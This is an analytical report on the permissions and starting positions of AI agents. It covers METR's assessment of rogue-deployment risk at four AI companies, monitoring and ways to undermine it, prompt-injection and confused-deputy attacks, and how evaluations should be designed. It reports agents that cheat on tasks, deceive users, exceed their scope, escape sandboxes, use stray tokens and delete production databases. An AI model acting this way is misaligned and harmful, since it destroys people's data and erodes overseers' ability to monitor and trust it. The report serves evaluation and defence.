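The missing safeguards also mattered, since Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth. A monitor that reviewed the agents' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated led it to the same conclusion.

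Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the belief that nothing is real also occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models in its internal deployment traffic showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time. An agent working in a company might make the same mistake about a real customer database, and AISI's replays suggest that correcting the mistake would not always stop the agent.

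## Employee permissions: METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the agents that their staff used for everyday work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16, a few months before the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI, in which the agents had orders to attack a practice target. The report is the best public evidence on the permissions that AI companies give the agents their staff use.

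### Terms of access

Before its 2026 pilot, METR had reviewed internal risks only by checking a company's own argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage. In the 2026 pilot, METR wrote the assessment itself and covered each company as a whole, regardless of which models it had released. An assessment tied to public release would miss models intended only for internal use. By August 2026, Anthropic had one such model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

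Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

METR gathered much of this information with a questionnaire. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the project, explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model was built to reason in some form other than words, and all four companies answered no, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months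 only a small group at METR could discuss them. Questions like these can check for known dangers but leave little room to discover unexpected ones, such as the shared package service through which OpenAI's agents got out in July.

The companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

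A company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with embarrassing answers had more reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices probably did little to weaken the general conclusion, but they make it hard to learn what any one company allows its agents to do.

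### Means, motive and opportunity

METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the question behind each term. They match the three-factor formula as follows:

| Factor in the formula | METR's term | METR's question, in short |
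|---|---|---|
| Position | None | – |
| Attempt, given position | Motive | Would agents attempt harmful actions? |
| Success, given attempt | Means | What can agents do? |
| Success, given attempt | Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? |

In a criminal case, "opportunity" usually means the suspect was in a position to commit the crime. METR uses it to mean the chance of getting past the safeguards, so its scheme splits the third factor into the agent's skill and the company's defences. The scheme has no separate term for the first factor, which is 1 for every agent a company runs on its own network.

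METR concluded that agents "plausibly" had all three factors. It did not put numbers on the factors or multiply them, so its conclusion is a judgment about what could happen, without an estimate of how often it would.

### The permissions of whoever started the agent

The scheme has no separate term for position, so an agent's permissions have no fixed place in it. *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, by Meyers, the head of the US law firm Akerman, discusses them under means, while the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Landmark new METR report* (2026) discusses them under opportunity. They fit better under position, because a company can change them without changing the model or its monitors.

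According to Meyers, METR judged that agents typically ran with permissions similar to those of the person who launched them. It did not see any of the four companies strictly limit the permissions of all agents or require human review of all their work. One company, which Meyers does not name, gave its agents separate login credentials with access limits tailored to them.

Most of these agents therefore had roughly the same starting position as AISI's agents did when AISI tested its own platform. At the four companies, however, this was normal practice, and one employee can launch many agents.

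In May 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it yet, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta. Under such a rule, an agent with one employee's login can't obtain the weights without a second person's approval. The agent could still try to persuade someone to approve, much as Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept its malicious code.

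METR's executive summary uses the word "typically" without giving the share of agents that had an employee's full permissions or the share of work that ran without a person watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, adds a little detail about one company. It describes Claude Opus 4.6 as widely used in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators. Anthropic also had software that reviewed its coding agent's activity afterwards, so at least some of the work done without an operator was checked. But according to thezvi, Anthropic's August report covers an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

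Anthropic's February report treats human oversight as central to the risk. It calls serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output. It calls sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Employee-level permissions without mandatory review move a company toward the second case. Anthropic nevertheless rated its overall risk as "very low but not negligible", partly because it did not believe that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals. In the formula, Anthropic relied on a low second factor to offset a first factor of 1.

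Meyers also cites a METR survey in which about 40% of people who work with agents let them run any command on low-stakes work. Later in the article he repeats the figure without mentioning low stakes, which makes it sound much more alarming. The figure probably comes from a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) conducted between February and April, which included questions about agents' permissions. If so, it is weak evidence about the four companies. METR found respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and 37% were academics or doctoral students. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. A random sample of 349 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the people who answered may use agents differently from those who didn't. METR recommends repeating the survey inside major AI companies.

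### Small but not robust

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's progress report, the agents could not have hidden a significant deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. "Small" means roughly the computing power the agent's user could access, according to 80,000 Hours. At Anthropic, that might have been enough to run about one copy of a frontier model.

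The agents' permissions explain much of the first half of this conclusion. Staff usually let their agents use the same tools they use, including those that start cloud computing jobs. An agent that starts such jobs as part of its work needs no privilege escalation to start one that nobody asked for, and the extra job may look the same as ordinary work on the network. The five-step route at AISI was much harder because the agent had to get past controls meant to stop it.

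METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. According to 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The same model, Opus 4.6, also did something closer to a rogue deployment. It was told to get answers from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free AI service and used that instead. Extra compute helps with almost any task, so an agent could have a reason to take some even if it didn't want power for its own sake. But using a free website is a much smaller step than secretly running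 more agents, and these cases don't show how often an agent would do the latter.

The second half of the conclusion depends on the agents' weaknesses. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting how an opponent would respond. Meyers reports that Redwood Research gave a model $5,000, an internet connection and four days to make as much money as it could, and in four runs it made nothing. METR also showed models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for undermining Anthropic's monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, the best internal Anthropic models could barely tell which were which. But 32 strategies is a small sample, so a model that sorted half of them correctly could have a true accuracy of up to about 68%.

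A deployment also becomes harder to hide the longer it runs. If monitoring catches each suspicious action with probability d, and the chances are independent, the probability that n actions all go unnoticed is

P(unnoticed) = (1 − d)ⁿ

Meyers writes that one company reported its monitoring caught more than 80% of harmful behaviour across a range of scenarios. At a catch rate of 80%, a single action would go unnoticed 20% of the time, and three in a row would all go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. A small deployment that needs one or two suspicious actions is therefore plausible, but one that needs dozens would almost certainly set off an alert.

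The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because every action in an unmonitored part of the network would go unnoticed. The 80% figure may also be too high for an agent that is trying to avoid detection. 80,000 Hours reports that a METR researcher who played the role of a hostile model with internal access at Anthropic estimated that the company would catch such a model within a few days, or weeks at most.

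The monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. They worked as well as they did partly because the models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, which let monitors read their plans. METR considers this crucial, and based its conclusion that the models needed to reason in writing partly on what the companies told it about how they were built. A model that could plan without writing would be harder to monitor, even if its permissions stayed the same.

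One of the main arguments in Anthropic's 2025 case for low risk, which METR had mostly accepted, was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes. By early 2026 that argument was much weaker, and the case for low risk relied more on agents' poor judgment and poor stealth. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The OpenAI incident in July, in which hundreds of agents worked together for days before anyone stopped them, suggests that this forecast was reasonable.

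### Forty-four incidents

METR collected cases of misbehaviour for the assessment and has kept adding to them. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

| Source | Incidents | How they entered the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests on the companies' models | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases of cheating |
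| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the pilot | 2 | The companies reported them privately and anonymously |

METR graded each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier. Opus 4.7 was also the agent in seven of the incidents, so a different ranker would have been a better choice.

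Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Some approached the severity of a minimal rogue deployment. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes most of the 24 public incidents occurred in real use. The catalogue is therefore better evidence than the security exercises of how agents behave in ordinary work.

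The 44 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many tasks they came from. METR chose its 18 after a quick, informal review of more than 100 solutions from its own tests that it judged to be cheating. The 24 public incidents depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic accounts for 21 of them, which may only mean that it publishes more detail than its competitors.

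METR's catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it would probably look the same if one agent in ten had successfully erased its traces. This also limits the most reassuring finding, that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes from that finding that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it, but acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

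### The second round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December it had not published a second Frontier Risk Report, but it had published two narrower assessments of Anthropic alone.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. These terms gave METR less independence than it had in the pilot, but Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

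The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If information about permissions were redacted in the same way, readers would see a conclusion about internal agents but could not check what those agents could access.

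No US federal framework required companies to allow independent assessment of these internal risks when Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* appeared. METR's pilot depended on the companies' consent. Its evidence on permissions at all four companies dates from March 2026.

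## Agents in ordinary companies that do damage with access they were given

Companies that don't develop frontier models also let agents work with their employees' access. In several incidents since mid-2025, an agent destroyed a company's data during routine work. Nobody had attacked these companies or told the agents to attack anything, so the incidents are evidence about the second factor, the chance that an agent attempts something harmful, even by mistake.

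An internal agent can cause harm in three ways. It can misuse access its employer granted, use credentials it finds in its environment, or follow instructions that an outsider has put where it will read them. None of these requires the agent to break through a security control.

### Deletions with granted access

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to stop changing the code, but it deleted the database. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

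The freeze was only an instruction, so it did not change the agent's permissions. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, complained that Replit had no planning-only mode, so the agent could delete things even during a discussion of what to do next. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible".

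The agent told Lemkin that there was no way to undo the deletion, but according to The Stack there were backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin later said he should have challenged the agent's claim. The agent had permission to delete a database but, as SaaStr points out, no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could have helped restore one.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs a platform for online data courses, describes a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that record on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to create a second copy of the infrastructure that already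 existed.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He also copied over the old record, and the agent loaded it in place of the new one. The agent then said it would have Terraform delete the resources, because that would be cleaner than removing them individually. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. But the old record listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's servers and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

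Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the damage happened only after Terraform received the missing record, which correctly listed what was in production. Grigorev had put both projects in one set-up to save $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice, and he calls the incident his own fault. The incident also shows a limit of human approval, because he saw the agent announce the damaging step and misunderstood it as the agent had.

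Both agents would have passed a test that scores only privilege escalation. When an agent already has permission to delete a database, the third factor, the chance of success, is close to 1, so the risk is roughly how often it tries. Over thousands of tasks, even a rare mistake becomes likely to cause a loss, whether or not the agent can escalate its permissions.

Cyera, which sells data-security products, finds a similar gap in security teams' threat lists in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*. It notes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its list for AI agents in 2026 assume an attacker. A list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does include the Replit deletion, but Cyera considers such cases marginal to that list because it is built around attackers.

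### Credentials left within reach

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it used an access token that nobody had given it, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data.

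When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the sequence of events. The agent also said it had violated a standing instruction against destructive commands. As the agent quoted it, that instruction was about version-control commands, so it may not have clearly covered deleting a storage volume.

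Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious. A narrower token could have kept the agent out of production. However, the restrictions Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only manage domains.

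Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when his customers were working from a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

Whether the agent escalated its privileges depends partly on how escalation is defined. It gained permissions that nobody had meant to give it, but it did not exploit a flaw to get them. The token was in a file it could already read, so it could reach production from its starting position. An evaluator can observe this behaviour only if the test environment contains stray credentials. AISI's staging copy had few traces of daily work, so it was probably a poor place to look for it.

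Real environments contain many such credentials, and coding agents add to them. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 exposed credentials in 1,994 public code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that some were in transcripts of agents' chats. The original files also remain on developers' machines, where the next agent may find them.

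GitGuardian, which sells leak-detection tools, counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at twice the rate of other changes. This doesn't show that AI tools caused the difference, because people who rely on them may also be less experienced.

An agent can also do harm by revealing a credential without using it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. The evidence for this case is much weaker than for the others because the affected company does not seem to have published a first-hand account. The article is also tagged with a product of the security vendor NordLayer, which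 suggests a commercial source.

| Incident | Access the task needed | Access that did the damage | How the agent had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A development database | The production database | Available by default |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Deletion of new duplicates | Deletion of the live platform | Granted for the clean-up, but too broad |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The staging environment | A token for the whole hosting account | Found in an unrelated file |
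| Code review, November 2026 | The code and its configuration | Every variable on the computer | Available by default |

Only Grigorev's task required permission to delete anything in the cloud, and even there the agent needed it only for the duplicates.

### An outsider's text and the confused deputy

An attacker who steers an agent from outside needs none of the agent's permissions. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an early version of this problem in a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it did not check whose authority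 it was using. Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy" because someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf.

An AI agent is especially vulnerable to outsiders misusing its access because the model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An outsider can put instructions in an email or on a web page and, if the model follows them, can use whatever access the agent has. If an agent reads mail from strangers, anyone who knows its address can try this. The risk for such an agent depends mainly on how often the model follows these instructions, which a test with only trusted inputs can't measure.

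WitnessAI, which sells AI security products, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider use an email to make the assistant collect internal files and send out their contents. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025, but similar problems remain common. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* that malicious web pages could exploit five popular coding tools to steal credentials and could get agents to disable their own safeguards.

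Docker describes a malicious software package that looked for a coding agent on the victim's machine and had it search for credentials. This is less like a confused deputy, because the package was already running on the machine and could probably have read the same files itself. The agent mainly saved it the work of searching, whereas the sender of an email to Copilot would have gained access to files they could not otherwise read.

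### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Most surveys of agents' permissions come from firms that sell ways to control them. BeyondID, an identity-security firm, surveyed US IT leaders in 2025. *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026) reports that only 30% of organizations regularly mapped non-human identities, such as agents' accounts, to critical assets. Without such a map, a company would struggle to work out what an agent can reach. Only 6% of security leaders said securing these identities was their hardest challenge. BeyondID presents this as a failure of governance, but it may mean that security leaders find other problems harder.

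SailPoint, which sells identity security, found that 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour, including unauthorized access to systems, according to OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025). A later survey by the IT analyst firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). The two surveys covered different groups and asked about different kinds of behaviour, so the lower figure isn't evidence of improvement.

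Such percentages also depend on how much companies use their agents. If every company in EMA's survey had run 10,000 independent tasks, the 65% figure would correspond to about one out-of-scope action in 9,500 tasks. If each had run only 100, it would correspond to about one in 96.

Many companies may not know what their agents have done, because when an agent uses an employee's login, the company's records may not show which of them did what. DTEX, which sells monitoring for insider threats, told an agent to take sensitive files from a company computer. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026), written by a DTEX director, reports that every action ran under the employee's credentials and looked normal. The test provides no evidence about whether an agent would take files without being told to.

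### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera, which sells the kind of controls it recommends, counted 188 cases of damage without an attacker. The count includes only publicly reported incidents. The newsletter mrdecentralize (2026) nevertheless described it as an "independent census".

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) describe Cyera's method in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They collected 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, research, the press and practitioners' reports. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including the 188.

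It isn't clear what the 188 cases have in common. An earlier version of Halamish and Tokarev's study describes them in one place as having no outside attacker and in another as involving production environments. The current version applies both conditions. The remaining 156 cases could therefore have involved an outside attacker, happened outside production, or both.

The categories don't add up either. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, a total of 218. If these are the 188 cases and some belong to more than one category, there must be at least 30 duplicate entries, but the study doesn't mention any overlap. Its text and its chart also divide the 137 cases differently:

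| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Sum | 137 | 138 |

Some of the examples only loosely fit the definition of an agent that damages a company's systems, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic, a customer-service chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database, and an agent that moved money between two of its user's own trading accounts. The earlier version also states that PocketOS permanently lost some data, a month after Railway had reported a full recovery.

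The underlying databases can also introduce errors. The OECD's tracker is mostly automated, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Its AI-generated entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were already working again.

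Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting in December. It attributes the rise to the greater autonomy of coding agents, which is plausible, but wider use and more press coverage would have the same effect. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database, one of Cyera's sources, relies on public media reports. Like METR's catalogue, Cyera's count can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

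These problems affect the most useful finding less. Deletions make up about half of the cases of real-world damage in either set of figures, and in almost all of them a coding agent could run destructive commands without confirmation, as in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. But deletions may be overrepresented, because people notice a missing database at once, while wrong figures that an agent enters in a company's accounts may go undetected for years.

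## Which starting positions an evaluation should use

Incident counts can't show how often agents attempt something harmful, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed in total. Evaluators can measure that rate, but it depends on the agent's starting position. The cases so far differ in almost every part of the starting position, so a company can't learn much about its own agents by comparing the outcomes directly.

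| | Practice networks | University network | AISI's platform | OpenAI incident | AISI incident | Four AI companies | Replit and PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | Inside, on an attack machine | A cloud machine with access to the network | A developer's virtual machine | A container connected to a package service | A virtual machine with open internet access | The company's own systems | A development or staging environment |
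| Credentials | None, or one user's login | A student's account | A researcher's permissions | A login for packages | None for outside services | Usually those of the employee who started the agent | Default access to production, or a token in an unrelated file |
| Information | In GOAD, likely usernames and passwords | The subnets in scope | Not reported | The task, plus other agents' notes | The task, plus other agents' notes | Whatever the employee can read | The project's files |
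| Tools | Attack tools | Attack tools | A command line | A command line and programming tools | Anything it could download | The tools that staff use | Coding tools and cloud commands |
| Instructions | Attack the network | Attack, but destroy nothing | Attack the platform | Attack one program through one weakness | Attack a practice network | Do ordinary work | Do ordinary work |
| Goal | Administrator rights or protected data | Serious weaknesses | Other researchers' data | A flag | A flag | Whatever the employee asks for | An app, or a repair |
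| Safeguards | Off in several tests | Dependent on the software around the model | Not reported | Filters off, sandbox flawed | Filters off, sandbox intact | Monitoring of varying quality | Written instructions |
| Defenders | None | Staff who let flagged actions through | Monitoring tools | Hugging Face's security team | General network monitoring | Company monitoring | None |
| Type of result | Success rate | Number and difficulty of weaknesses | Proof that a route existed | An attack nobody ordered | Attacks nobody ordered, in 10 of 122 runs | A judgment of what is plausible | Single losses |

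None of these agents had to break in, because somebody had given each one a place on a network. Several also had more access than their task needed. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that share infrastructure, gives a general reason for this. Organizations set permissions by role and change them slowly, but assign work by task, and tasks can change every hour. A role's permissions have to cover every task the role might include, so they are broader than almost any single task needs.

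The most important difference is in the agents' instructions. In all the cases where evaluators counted their runs, the agents had been told to attack. There is no usable count of tasks for the cases where agents were doing ordinary work. Evaluators therefore know most about agents that have been told to attack, and few deployed agents will ever be given that instruction.

The role of defenders also varied. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. These include one at Meta, where a testing error gave a model internet access and it exploited a weakness at another company. In Martin's view, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." That is true of AISI's case, but OpenAI's is less simple because an alert on June 27 reached staff who let the evaluation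 continue. A description of the defenders should therefore include who can stop a run and how quickly they are expected to do so.

### Agents and human insiders

Organizations already have a model of the human insider who misuses access granted by an employer, and it fits agents well at the start of a test. Insiders and agents both hold valid credentials and may know the network better than an outside attacker would, and their harmful actions can look much like their ordinary ones. Some human insiders also do damage by mistake, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did.

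The comparison with a dishonest employee becomes less accurate once the work begins, because a dishonest employee usually acts alone or with a few trusted people, while a company may run thousands of copies of one agent. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of finding a route to protected data, the chance that at least one of 50 copies finds one is 64%. *From Controlled to the Wild*, which proposes a way to score penetration-testing agents on realistic targets, has evaluators run the same agent repeatedly and also score its results cumulatively. A company that plans to run many copies needs the cumulative figure, because the rate per run describes only one agent.

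Copies can also help each other without planning to. OpenAI found that unauthorized contact often began when one agent left a note or file in an external system, usually as a memory aid, and other agents came across it. The first message on the package service, on May 12, was a request for a missing file. Agents may also leave traces in a victim's systems. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company by mistake, it found user accounts whose names referred to a security exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them.

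Models also differ from human insiders in motive. Investigators of human insiders may look for debts or a grudge, but Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had any goal beyond the assigned exercise. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, and it tried to give up eight times, but the command to stop did not work. It went on to break into other people's machines, whereas an employee in that position would probably have told somebody.

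Incentives still have some influence. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 conditions across 11 simulated office settings and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* summarizes the results. Giving a model an explicit goal raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did implying that the people around it had different aims. Other instructions, such as to act independently or to consult people when unsure, also had large effects. Evaluators should therefore record a standing instruction not to give up, like the one in AISI's July test, as carefully as they record a password.

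Much of what penetration testers do at the start of a test also applies to evaluating agents. Evaluators can start the agent inside the network, give it the account it would have in its job, include an administrator's position as the worst case, and list any help they add later separately. Keeping the defenders unaware of the test is also still useful.

The conventions for running a test need more changes. A human team can run one engagement and record the routes it found, but an agent may behave differently each time, so evaluators need many runs with a full reset between them. Agents also seem to need the scope in writing and a working way to stop or ask for help. Evaluators also can't rely on an agent's own report of success. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. If some successes came from exploiting the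 test, the success rate overstates the agent's capability.

### Too much access, or too clean a network

Critics can rightly say that starting an agent inside the network exaggerates the danger from outside attackers, who would first have to break in. In the earlier example with invented numbers, leaving out the outsider's 5% chance of getting in would turn a 3% risk into a 60% one. Happe and Cito justify the assumption on the ground that an attacker will eventually reach the network, but that doesn't establish how likely a particular attacker is to get in.

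The objection doesn't apply to a deployed agent's starting position, because the organization has already given the agent that access. It does apply to anything evaluators add that the job doesn't include, such as attack tools, a budget of 100 million tokens or a version of the model without safeguards. Evaluators should give the agent the access it has at work. Making it start outside the organization would leave those additions in place.

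Test networks can also make agents look safer than they are, because these networks leave out things that agents can misuse in real ones. The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token from an unrelated file, and the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on July 19 used a key that earlier agents had left behind. A tidy test network contains neither credential, and it may also lack shared services like OpenAI's package service. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a study of how coding benchmarks go wrong, warns that test cases that share an environment can interfere with one another. It also describes agents that use a permitted service for operations their task doesn't need, and finds that no existing framework fully prevents this.

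Evaluators can partly answer the objection by planting credentials and shared services. A planted token shows what an agent does when it finds one, but the company has to search its own systems to learn how often its agents would come across a real one.

A model may also notice that a token was planted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that suspects a test may behave worse or better than it would at work. The best remedy so far is to make the test as much like real work as possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) tested models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI lab, and none could reliably distinguish the test's transcripts from real deployment records.

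There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Extra tools mostly raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, while missing credentials can lower both that chance and the chance that the agent makes an attempt. The size of each error also depends on the company.

### Starting from real permissions and changing one condition

The baseline should be the agent as the company runs it, with the same permissions, standing instructions, software, token budget and safeguards, in a staging copy without real data. Evaluators instruct the agent to carry out attacks to measure its capability, and give it ordinary tasks to measure its propensity. They should report the two results separately, because a change in the set-up can improve one and worsen the other. A task-completion score can't replace either result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures out-of-scope actions on harmless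 tasks, points out that an agent can destroy production credentials and still get full marks on a coding benchmark because it completed the task.

Evaluators can then change one condition and repeat the tests. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident without changes, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the company had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. *SudoBench* (2026) systematically varies what the agent is told about permissions. In some versions of its tests, the agent learns only who sent a request and whether the system has verified the sender. In others, it also gets a list of what the sender may read or write.

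For an internal agent, four changes seem the most informative.

Evaluators can plant a **dummy credential** where the agent will come across it. The credential opens nothing and records any use, so the test measures attempts without risking damage. The test should also include a small setback, like the credential mismatch at PocketOS. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an ordinary tool fails temporarily and a more powerful substitute is available. The untrained model chose more authority than it needed in about 45% of cases. A prompt that drew attention to privileges reduced this only to about 41%, or to about 38% in a model trained to use less privilege.

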